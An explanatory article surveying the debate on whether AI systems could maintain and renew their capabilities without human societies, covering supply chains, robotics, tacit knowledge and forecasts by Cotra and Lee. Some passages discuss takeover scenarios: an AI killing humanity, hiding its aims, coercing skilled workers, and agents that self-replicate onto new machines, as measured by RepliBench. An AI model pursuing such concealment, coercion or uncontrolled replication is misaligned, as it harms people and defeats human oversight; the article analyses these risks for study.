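# Whether AI systems could maintain and renew their knowledge and capabilities without human societies

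## What self-sufficiency would require of AI systems

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work only people once did, such as writing, translating, programming and recognising images. The most capable of them learned largely from text and pictures that people made, and they run in data centres that people build, power and repair. It is an open question whether they could keep their abilities, renew them and recover them after a loss if human input stopped. Human input means anything people supply to them: data, judgement, physical labour, parts, power or institutions. People who have studied the question give answers that differ by decades.

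*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022), a preprint mainly about software design, gives an early statement of the problem. It says that if humanity ended today, AI would end too, and that a system meant to outlast people would have to operate autonomously, find energy, manipulate physical objects, repair itself and replicate. This is a reasonable outline of the physical requirements, but it doesn't address where the system would get the knowledge for this work or how that knowledge would stay correct.

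### How a model learns and acts

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the network an example, compares the output with a target, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the target is usually the next fragment of a text that a person wrote. After many such adjustments, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and technique that no programmer entered by hand. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, the matching software and suitable chips can run the model. The file can be copied exactly, unlike a teacher's knowledge.

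The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, describes how developers train a model in stages. Developers and hired data workers first collect and clean the training data, much of it from the internet. Pre-training then exposes the network to billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses and takes a lot of labour, though artificially generated data has begun to reduce that labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars.

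Two methods of post-training differ in how much they need people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics and programming, the reward depends on whether an answer passes an external check for correctness. An external check is a test of a model's output that does not rely on that model to determine the result, such as a compiler (the program that turns written code into something a machine can run), a proof checker or a measurement. These checks can run without anyone present, but people still wrote the compiler and built the measuring instrument, so a check that is independent of the model is not necessarily independent of people.

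Inference means running a trained model. It ordinarily doesn't change the model's weights, so a model that has helped with a thousand repairs has the same weights as it had before the first. An agent is a model that acts through tools. Developers connect the model to software that lets it plan, store notes, browse the web, write and run programs, or control a robot. The software feeds the results back to the model until the task is finished or has failed. A person usually gives the agent its goal in plain language.

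### What people supply now

Before a model is released, people supply its training text, judge which outputs are good or bad, and choose what to work on. After release, developers gather users' complaints, retrain the model on small amounts of new material, and connect it to databases of recent facts, which keeps it current without repeating pre-training. Other people maintain the operating systems, networks and software libraries on which every model runs.

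AI software depends on a physical industry, which Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee describe in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Cotra works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Lee is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Workers mine quartz, others turn it into thin sheets of silicon, and chip factories, known as fabs, etch circuits into the sheets. Power stations need operators, and data centres need cooling and repair. Lee adds jobs that diagrams of the AI industry rarely show, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or crawling under buildings to connect it. The work is also spread across many places, so if a material comes from one mine in Chile, somebody has to be there.

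Supply chains depend on institutions. A chip factory can buy a replacement part because firms honour contracts, banks clear payments, ports stay open and technical schools train people who can make the part. An inventory of equipment would omit these arrangements, but an AI system that had to do without people would still need them or some substitute.

Nobody has counted how many people all this takes. Cotra guesses that tens of millions are needed to sustain the present population of AI systems, and Lee does not dispute the figure. Cotra asks for someone to replace her guess by mapping the whole chain step by step.

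The share of work that machines already do is a poor guide to how well they would manage without people. In a 2026 post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but by 100% without people, because the machines would stop running. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines each multiply what the other can do. She thinks removing people has always cut output to zero in every major sector. AI research may become an exception. She thinks teams of agents left to do it alone would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but she says this is not obvious, and it would not entirely shock her if agents could already make slow progress.

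### Keeping, renewing and rebuilding

"Could AI carry on without us?" runs together three tasks that call for different abilities and fail at different speeds.

Keeping means running existing models at their current level, which takes electricity, cooling, working software and spare parts. Power would be the first of these to fail. An imagined timeline in The Roko Report, a newsletter, puts the first cooling failures in data centres about a week after people disappear, and the permanent loss of cloud-based models within a month, as power stations run out of fuel or shut down. The timeline is speculation with no engineering data behind it, but it is useful for the order of events and the rough scale of days to weeks. Even that would vary from place to place, because a rooftop solar panel can work for 25 years or more, while a gas-fired station depends on continued fuel deliveries. The weights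 would survive an outage intact on disk, but nobody would be there to turn the machines back on. Over years, keeping would also require manufacturing, since chips, pumps and disks wear out and something has to make new ones.

To renew their knowledge, AI systems would have to update it as the world changes. A model with fixed weights does not forget, but its knowledge goes out of date over months to years. Without people, there would be no new laws, slang or consumer software to learn, but other changes would require new knowledge. Machines would age beyond anything covered in their manuals, stocks of parts would run out, and the systems would have to find substitutes that nobody had described. To learn how to handle these changes, they would need new information from the physical world and some way to tell good solutions from bad ones.

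Lee illustrates the difficulty of rebuilding a lost ability with a thought experiment in which every employee in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart the fabs. The obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. His example is a technician in Taiwan who knows which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. Lee admits that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view, so "decades" is an informed guess. It also assumes a favourable case, because billions of people with hands, tools and schools would be available to restart the fabs.

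The popular-science article *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?*, from Techno-Science, describes a further difficulty for machines as a circular dependency, in which the robots that keep chip factories running need chips from those factories. As long as production continues, this is no worse than farmers' dependence on food. But if production stops everywhere at once, for instance after a severe solar storm, there may be no working machines left to restart it.

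Tacit knowledge is part of cumulative culture, the knowledge people build up over generations by learning from others, which goes beyond what one person could invent alone. A modern chip fab depends on cumulative culture at every step. A language model's training text records much of it, though by definition not the tacit part. An AI population cut off from people would start with a large amount of recorded knowledge, but it is uncertain how well it could add to that knowledge.

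Success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others. Solar panels and a store of spare parts might keep a model answering questions for years while it learned nothing. Agents that excelled at research could still lack a factory in which to use their discoveries.

### Cotra's definition and its test

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a standard that covers all three tasks. She defines self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems with the physical industry to keep running and making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. She proposed this standard because she found "artificial general intelligence", the usual name for AI that matches people in all areas, too vague to forecast. She also had in mind the danger of AI systems killing everyone, which would end their own existence too if they were not yet self-sufficient.

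Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had proposed a test similar to Cotra's. Coinlive reported that he would call an AI generally intelligent if, with humans suddenly gone and the AI placed in robot bodies, it could carry civilisation forward by itself. His test assumes the robot bodies, while Cotra's requires that enough robots, power stations and chip fabs already exist, and that AI systems can operate them, on the day the people die.

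Whether AI systems could survive without people can depend on whether they already run their supply chain or are only capable of running it. Cotra imagines systems that could do every job in that chain while people still build and maintain the power stations by hand. If the people died, the systems might be unable to build robots fast enough to save the grid, although she allows that they might find an ingenious solution. Her definition therefore requires that AI systems actually be deployed in these jobs. She considers this requirement an advantage because she expects companies to automate soon after AI becomes capable of the work. A reader who doubts that can still use the test, but would expect a longer gap between AI being able to run the industry and actually running it.

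In the study of self-replicating machines, closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that an industrial system can supply from within. A factory that makes its own robot arms but buys the motors has partial closure. Cotra's test allows no permanent outside supplier, and the few attempts to measure closure have dealt with far simpler systems than a chip industry. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of how automation might speed up industry, takes the optimistic view that once machines can do all physical labour, AI-directed robots can do every economic task, including making more robots. The inference is sound if machines can do literally all physical labour, but robots that could do all but a few of the jobs would still come to a halt when the missing jobs needed doing.

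Growth would require more of AI systems than survival. To survive, in Cotra's account in Planned Obsolescence, the systems would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace the equipment that runs them. To grow, they might at first fit more copies on the same chips by using more efficient code or smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Once those savings ran out, every increase in numbers would require more quartz, wafers, buildings and power. Continued growth would exhaust the convenient sources of materials and energy and might heat or pollute the surroundings, so the systems would need science and technology that people never developed. An AI population that held its numbers steady for a century would therefore fail the test as she words it. For the narrower question of whether knowledge and capability could last, steady survival would be enough, provided that it included replacing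 the chips.

A program that copies itself onto rented computers falls far short of this standard, although descriptions of such programs can sound similar. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent that earns money, pays for its own computing and spreads to new machines "without requiring ongoing human participation in its operational lifecycle". "Human participation" here means the involvement of an owner or operator. The agent would still need customers to pay it and data-centre staff to run the inference, computing and storage services it buys. If everyone died, its income would stop at once, and its rented machines would shut down when the power failed.

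Tests of self-copying have the same limit, since even a perfect score would show only that a model can move between computers that people keep running. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the component skills, such as obtaining computing power independently, with a set of tasks called RepliBench. Several of these skills are improving, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, though only in controlled and simplified environments. Success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, but AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. The trends report draws on results from the third quarter of 2025, and newer models may well do better.

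Before her test has a clear answer, Cotra expects a period in which AI systems do most of the research and robots are common, but people still do odd jobs throughout the chain. Nobody would know how replaceable those people were or be able to run the experiment to find out.

One view is that AI systems will depend on human societies for a long time, because physical work is slow to automate and people and institutions hold much of the necessary knowledge. Lee gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance within 20 years. The other view is that AI systems could learn or work out whatever they lack once enough of the industry is automated. Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not within 10 years. The two sides disagree about whether a population of AI systems would lose knowledge as isolated human groups have, whether models degrade when their training data no longer comes from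 people, and whether agents can make real discoveries and pass them on. They also disagree about whether AI systems could restore software, machines and lost skills without people to consult.

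## The case that AI systems depend on human societies

The view that AI systems will need people for a long time rests on two arguments. The first is that people discover new things, while today's models mainly pass on and rearrange what people have found. The second is that people run the power stations, make the spare parts and repair the machines. Either argument could be wrong even if the other is right, so each needs to be tested separately.

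### Models as a way of passing on what people know

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea, usually assumed in discussions of AI, that a large model is an agent with an intelligence of its own. The paper compares large models with writing, print and libraries, which it calls cultural technologies because they let people use what other people have learned. It also compares them with markets and bureaucracies, which are social technologies that condense what millions of people know and want into something simple enough to act on. For example, a buyer needs to know only the price of a good, not how anyone made it. Like a price, a model leaves out most of the detail. It condenses an enormous body of text into statistical patterns and can then rework them, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

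On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's outputs. Gopnik illustrates this with a folktale, which the Templeton Foundation retells. Travellers claim they can make soup from stones, and the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken to the pot. The soup is rich only because of what the villagers added.

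Farrell and his co-authors think models lack the abilities people use to add to shared knowledge. People perceive a changing world and act on it, build a picture of how it works, revise the picture as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies spread the results. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," they write.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) had already tested this idea in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They define imitation broadly, as applying existing skills and knowledge to cases that resemble known ones. This includes small steps, such as inferring from a short ladder that reaches one shelf that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. Innovation produces knowledge that nobody has passed on, and in their view it depends on contact with the world.

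Their tool test posed problems such as drawing a circle without a compass. The choices were a ruler, which people associate with compasses; a round-bottomed teapot, which could be used to trace a circle; and a stove, which is irrelevant. In the imitation task, participants picked the object that went best with a compass, and in the innovation task, the one that would solve the problem. The early results below come from 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models.

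| Participant | Imitation task, % correct | Innovation task, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88 | 85 |
| Adults | 85 | 96 |
| GPT-4 | 83 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 59 |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70 | 58 |
| FLAN-T5 | 75 | 46 |
| text-davinci-003 | 60 | 9 |

Every model did worse when it had to find a new use for an object, whereas the adults did better. The weakest model scored 9%, well below the one third expected from guessing, which fits the researchers' observation that models tended to pick the ruler. But the wide range of scores weakens the case for a lasting barrier. The five models, now several generations old, all learned largely from text, yet they scored between 9% and 76%, and GPT-4 came within ten points of the children. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-4's lead came from training on images or from human feedback.

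A second set of experiments used a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one block is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. General knowledge was little help because the team had invented both the machine and the word. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. Several language models failed to infer the rule from written descriptions of the children's trials. This comparison is less even than the tool test, since the children chose their own experiments and the models only got a record of them. Two reinforcement-learning programs, which do learn by acting, also struggled, even though their training had covered every possible kind of rule. Some of the language models cited the team's earlier blicket papers as the source of their answers, so a published test can end up measuring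 what models remember instead of what they can discover.

### What would happen if the contributions stopped

The two papers' premises imply that AI models would get no new observations if human contributions stopped, though neither paper discusses a world without people. A model could still summarise and recombine the information it already had, and Farrell and colleagues think recombination might reveal patterns that no person had noticed. But as equipment aged and conditions changed, that information would cover fewer and fewer of the problems that arose.

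The distinction that Yiu and colleagues draw leads to the narrower prediction that systems trained only on text and images would still handle familiar problems but fail at those that required new causal knowledge. Systems that act on the world and learn from the results might avoid this failure. The psychologists explicitly allow for this, because they think some robots and reinforcement-learning programs learn more as children do, though in 2023 they found such systems extremely limited.

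Farrell and Shalizi (2026) explain in *AI as Social Technology* that unfamiliar problems are hard for a statistical model because training optimizes for average performance, trading some accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. The model may give no sign when it reaches a situation where it is unreliable.

In *After software eats the world, what comes out the other end?*, Farrell describes asking Google's NotebookLM to make a podcast about his newsletter. He had written that replacing economic sanctions with tariffs would be a disaster, but the podcast presented this as an argument for replacing them. Each error he noticed turned an unusual claim into a commonplace one. He concludes that heavy use of models will make culture more uniform, and he thinks this is more likely than model collapse, the decay that can follow when models train on their own output. One writer's trial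 of one product is thin evidence, and he was writing about a culture that still included people. If he is right, though, a machine society would have trouble maintaining its equipment, because models tend to treat unusual problems, such as an odd fault in a thirty-year-old pump, as common ones.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised an objection to Gopnik's view in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an October 2025 episode of *Conversations with Tyler*. He said that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can prove some theorems, and that almost every day AI produces a small discovery that was not already on the internet. Gopnik replied that people have left many records of how they reason, and that the models find and reproduce patterns in those records. She said she would be impressed if AI systems designed experiments that revealed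 something new about the world. Cowen said they already do that in biology, but she was not persuaded.

Her point about borrowed patterns doesn't settle much, because scientists also learn to reason from teachers and books, and nobody thinks that makes their results less new. Her proposed test is more useful because an AI system could pass or fail it. Proving a new theorem would not be enough to pass, since software can check a proof without measuring anything, but it would be evidence against the stronger claim that models can only pass on what people already know.

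Proponents of the knowledge argument do not claim that it shows AI must always depend on people. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not seek out truths about the world, since human brains do it. But they say that existing systems are very far from this and that making large models larger will not get them there. One part of the argument would hold permanently, which is that a model whose only source is a fixed stock of human text cannot learn a fact that the text neither contains nor implies, though an agent connected to a laboratory has another source.

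A series of experiments that AI systems chose, carried out and interpreted themselves would refute the argument if the results held up and later systems built on them. If people picked the questions or threw out the bad answers, the systems would still depend on people.

### Why killing everyone would be suicide for an AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, makes the upkeep argument in reply. It says that both sides can lose a conflict, and that if everyone dropped dead in a society like today's, the AI would probably not survive either.

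The argument starts from electricity. Data centres draw it from a grid, and people run the grid's power stations. The grid has countless parts that can break, and making replacements requires people. Processors also wear out, within years rather than decades, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. A few key firms in different parts of the world handle each step. Much of the knowledge behind those steps is local and tacit. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to copy it. An AI that killed these people would therefore destroy the system that keeps it running.

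The claims about power, parts and supply chains describe who does the work now, and they would stop being true as machines took over the jobs. The claim about knowledge could still hold after that. AI Impacts points out that most people have good hands and still find particular skills hard to learn, so a robot with human dexterity would not automatically know how to make chips. Lee's thought experiment about the vanished chip workers rests on the same idea. Here the upkeep argument depends on the knowledge argument. A model cannot learn unwritten skills from text, so it would have to learn them from people at work or by trial and error. If it is poor at discovery, the loss of the engineers would be much harder to recover from.

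AI Impacts agrees that a capable enough AI "potentially could" work all this out for itself, but says that it would first have to test its skills across the whole supply chain. Otherwise its future would depend on abilities it had never used. It could run the tests in advance, but people would notice an AI making its own semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could also force or persuade skilled workers to keep working until it had learned their jobs. But it would then need the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world, which AI Impacts thinks would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group.

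The reply about detection is the weakest of these. It depends on an AI needing to practise in secret, but companies may well pay for the practice. If a manufacturer hands its factory over to AI systems because they cost less than technicians, the systems practise openly and nobody tries to stop them.

AI Impacts also considers an AI that does not care whether it survives. The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, which would need to survive long enough to pursue them. An AI without such goals would have less reason to avoid destroying itself, but also less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. AI Impacts grants that it might still do so, since some people commit murder-suicide. Motive affects how likely an AI is to attack, but not what would happen to the machines if people died of something else, such as a plague.

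A commenter on the post fairly objects that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the interesting question is how long. The post doesn't help answer this because it never considers the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to ease it. For example, a stockpile of spare processors might let the AI run for years rather than months before shutting down.

The upkeep argument shows that AI systems depend on human societies for now. AI systems and robots would refute it by running every step from the mine to the finished chip, along with the power supply, for long enough to encounter faults that no manual describes. One chip factory running without technicians would partly refute it and would bear directly on the claim about engineers' knowledge.

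### Why Lee expects the robots to take decades

Cotra and Lee debate how long the dependence will last. Lee thinks 20 years is the earliest that self-sufficient AI sounds plausible, and he gives it less than a 10% chance by then. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%. These figures imply a chance of more than 40% that it happens between 20 and 50 years from now, and of 30 to 40% that it happens later.

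Lee's forecast comes from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, which are wheeled boxes that carry lunch along the pavement at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee does not know exactly why, since he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. He suspects that the company had to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to look after them, and that delivering lunches earned too little to pay for fast growth.

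He draws a similar lesson about software from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, he says, cars from the self-driving taxi company Waymo handled 99% of situations correctly, but observers found it very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%. Waymo's technology now works, but he still expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time.

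Self-sufficient AI would need far more versatile machines than these, and Lee thinks it would need humanoid robots. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

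Lee accepts that forecasters can extrapolate manufacturing costs, which tend to fall predictably as output grows, but he is more worried about repair. If a robot's elbow motor wears out after a week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody can afford to use it. A thousand robots that each broke down once a week would need about 140 repairs a day, which Lee thinks an AI could manage, but a hundred million would need about 14 million a day.

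Demand for humanoid robots is also lower than their versatility might suggest. For most tasks, Lee says, a simpler machine can already do 90% of the work more cheaply, as long as a person sets the box of parts beside it. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. That could keep people working throughout the supply chain for decades.

Two companies are a small sample, and some of their obstacles were social. A machine society would have no regulators and would not need to make a profit on lunches. But under Cotra's definition, the robots must already be at work on the day people die, so companies would have to build them up beforehand, while they still had to obtain permits and cover costs.

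The difference between industries is a more serious problem for Lee's comparison. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that automating a chip factory would bring a far greater reward than automating lunch deliveries. Lee agreed that building more chip factories would be profitable, but he doubted that routine labour was the bottleneck. The scarce resource might be the tacit knowledge of Taiwanese specialists, which robots would not supply.

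Despite his "never," Lee thinks enough clever AI systems would probably find a way to become self-sufficient, though it might take decades of work and a different kind of technology. To explain the difficulty, he compares the human body to a bird. Engineers build aircraft that outdo birds in some respects, but they are nowhere close to building one that is as energy efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. The human body may likewise have advantages that steel and plastic cannot match, such as a finger that heals after a cut.

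He also says what would change his mind. He will watch how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, and above all what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. A rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest to him that he is wrong, even if they had clumsy hands, because people could redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential.

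## The case that AI systems could sustain themselves, alone or with few people

Cotra agrees with Lee that AI systems could not survive without people today. But in a January 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. If a plague killed everyone in early 2036, she wrote, AI systems could probably keep living, growing and evolving for centuries afterwards.

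### Why Cotra expects it within ten years

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots do so little useful work. Cotra says manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of them. She leans towards blaming the robots' AI rather than their bodies, and thinks AI was also the main obstacle for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI would make humanoid robots useful, including many of those already built, without a breakthrough in motors or joints.

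Lee doubts that robot bodies are good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. As Collier, the moderator, recalled it, an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that engineers lack even the sensors to collect training data on touch. She also gave the usual reply that other kinds of sensors might compensate. Self-driving cars use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to make up for what cameras can't do and the human eye can, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

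Some historical evidence supports Cotra's view. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. He also notes that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. So crude hands can evidently do skilled work when a competent mind controls them. But these examples don't answer Lee's worry about repair, because people maintained all of this equipment.

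Cotra expects the better minds to come from AI systems that do AI research. In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines three thresholds that any industry could cross. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely produce something without people, and "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed the work up, as removing the person now would in a chess team of one person and one computer.

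She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. At parity, she says, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. The resulting systems would probably learn new skills, including mining, chip-making and controlling robots, from far less data than today's systems need. After that, automating AI production would mainly require installing these systems in enough places and building enough machines for them to control.

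These guesses put supremacy in AI research about five years away. Cotra's ten-year forecast would then leave roughly five more years for the physical work, less than the 10 to 20 years Lee allows for mass-producing a capable robot. The forecasts differ partly because Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work in parallel, so work on the factories could begin before the research is finished.

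She thinks companies have strong reasons to do this. AI developers are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes their most advanced chips, and she expects demand to outrun its expansion within a year or two. Anyone who could build and run more fabs without waiting for scarce specialists would profit. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the systems were capable enough. The industry is lightly regulated and quick to adopt new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of a supplier that automated too slowly. Earlier AI systems would also be in place by then, making their successors quicker to install.

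This reasoning is more convincing for chip factories than for the rest of the supply chain. Electricity grids and mines are heavily regulated in many countries, and an AI company has little reason to buy every small firm that makes a valve or a seal. Collier similarly asked who would automate production of the thousands of upstream components where the incentive is weaker.

Cotra thinks general-purpose robots could do the many kinds of physical work involved. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, one task at a time. Then developers trained models on a very broad range of text, and the models learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at about the same time. She expects physical work to follow a similar pattern. Factory robots repeat a few motions, and self-driving cars cope with a wide range of situations but can only drive. A general-purpose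 robot could move from mining to construction to repairing other robots, so nobody would need a business case for automating each obscure job. Given an unfamiliar task, it would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

The comparison with language is imperfect because developers could train language models on an enormous stock of text that people had already written, whereas no similar stock of recorded touch and movement exists. Developers have begun to build one by recording people as they operate robots remotely, and Binder reports that robots trained this way can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Cotra would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if this kind of technology stagnated over the next couple of years. She would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If someone could, the obstacle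 is cost, which usually falls as production grows; otherwise, engineers are missing something more basic.

### A route that bypasses the factories

Cotra describes a second route, which might come sooner. AI systems much more intelligent than any person could direct people and robots in biology and chemistry laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January post, she imagines that AI programs might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours using abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen.

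Machines that could copy themselves from common elements would not need chip fabs or distant mines, so much of the upkeep argument would not apply to them. Bacteria already copy themselves this way, but it does not follow that anything so small could run a capable AI system, or that such a system could design a machine like this. Cotra says only that she finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. She and Lee disagree about how quickly superhuman systems could discover radically new technology.

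The second route also makes her forecast harder to test. Slow progress in robotics would be evidence against the first route but would provide little evidence about the second, which might show few visible signs before it succeeded.

### Advantages of digital workers

Even if robots only matched human workers physically, one advantage they would have over a human workforce is that their software could be copied. Living things are tied to particular bodies, but *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) notes that AI software can be duplicated and stored almost independently of the hardware. A chip engineer takes years to train and eventually retires, while a model that had learned the same job could start work in a second factory as soon as a person or another program copied the file.

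A model's weights also do not age as a brain does, but the chips that run them wear out. AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, lasts about five to seven years. AI systems maintaining themselves on such chips would have to replace roughly 14 to 20% of them each year to keep their computing power steady.

If AI could fully substitute for people, the workforce could also grow many times faster than it does now. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* sets out the reasoning behind many forecasts of rapid growth, which is that companies can double the number of AI chips every year, while the human population can't grow that fast.

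These workers could also think for longer than any person. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI researchers could run much faster than human brains and in parallel. They could spend the equivalent of a million years studying a branch of mathematics that was only five years old, or work on one problem for thousands of human lifetimes. One system could be expert in many sciences and apply ideas from one to another. If a machine society's equipment developed an unfamiliar fault, thousands of copies could look for the cause at once.

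AI systems would still have to try their fixes on real equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that extra thinking becomes less useful when laboratories and physical labour are scarce, or when each experiment has to wait for the one before. They expect AI systems to get around much of this with simulations, old data and better-designed experiments. These methods would help more with a well-understood chemical process than with a worn bearing whose condition nobody had recorded.

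Shared memory is less developed than the other advantages. Copies begin with the same knowledge, but what one copy learns at work reaches the others only through notes or further training of the weights. Cotra mentions in her later post that coding agents can already start other agents, give them instructions and leave them notes. In her January post, though, she says that agents still lag behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, and she thinks this helps explain why they do worse on long, open-ended projects. Maintaining a society's own power stations for decades would be such a project.

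### How fast automated industry could grow

Cotra's timetable requires a very large number of machines within a few years. Ordinary industry cannot expand that quickly because new machines need workers, and doubling a country's factories does not double its workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this limit would disappear if human-level AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labour. Robots could then extract materials and build more robots, along with the factories, power stations and chips those robots would need.

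They see control and cost as the two main barriers to such robots. They say today's general-purpose robots are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person, but they expect better AI to fix this. To estimate how far costs could fall, they look to solar power, whose price fell by about 20% with each doubling of the total installed. If robot prices fell at the same rate, expanding production from about 10,000 robots a year to a billion would make each robot about 97.5% cheaper.

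Growth would compound if automated factories built more factories. Suppose they can build an equal number of new factories in two years, and their owners assign 75% of them to this work while the rest make other goods. A hundred factories would become 175 after two years, and the number would double about every 2.5 years (2 × ln 2 / ln 1.75). Two years is a reasonable guess, since new power stations and high-tech factories now take one to three years to build, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output might double every few years or even months, though they say they are unsure how high the peak rate would be.

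Binder used data on real industries instead of the imagined factories. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder took the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, and replaced human workers with robots and chips that the industries would have to make for themselves. He then used a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could grow.

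Binder found that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changed the result, because they are a small part of total output. The speed comes mostly from reinvestment. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because there would be no one to staff extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested half of its output would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower in the early years, since few autonomous robots exist and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and another two years the second time.

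Both calculations assume the step that Lee disputes. Binder assumes AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he says that current systems are not close to this. He also assumes that such AI could operate whatever machines the work required. Each entry in his tables covers a whole industry, so they can't be used to check whether a robot could do a particular awkward job within it. His calculation is useful evidence that materials and construction times need not hold growth back for decades, but not that the robots would work.

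Current robot production is too small to show whether AI systems could sustain themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* reports that humanoid robot production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage. But going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing instead of productive work.

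Binder has a good reply to the worry that a few tasks left undone by robots would prevent rapid growth, though it assumes that human workers are still alive. If people still had to do one task in 20, he says, workers could move to it from the other 19, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran short of people.

### How few people would be enough

An economy might therefore need much less human work for each unit of output and still depend on people completely. Forethought expects the first stage of rapid industrial growth to come from AI directing human workers, because this requires only better thinking by AI and no new robots. In the *Asterisk* debate, Cotra asked Lee about an extreme version, in which a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work the AI tells them. Lee thought this would take far more than a thousand people, and he hoped they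 wouldn't put up with it. But he thought something like it would be theoretically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can at a reasonable cost.

Lee's answer suggests he expects AI systems to learn to run an economy well before they can do without human physical labor. His doubts about tacit knowledge still apply, because an AI that directs unskilled workers must know what to tell them.

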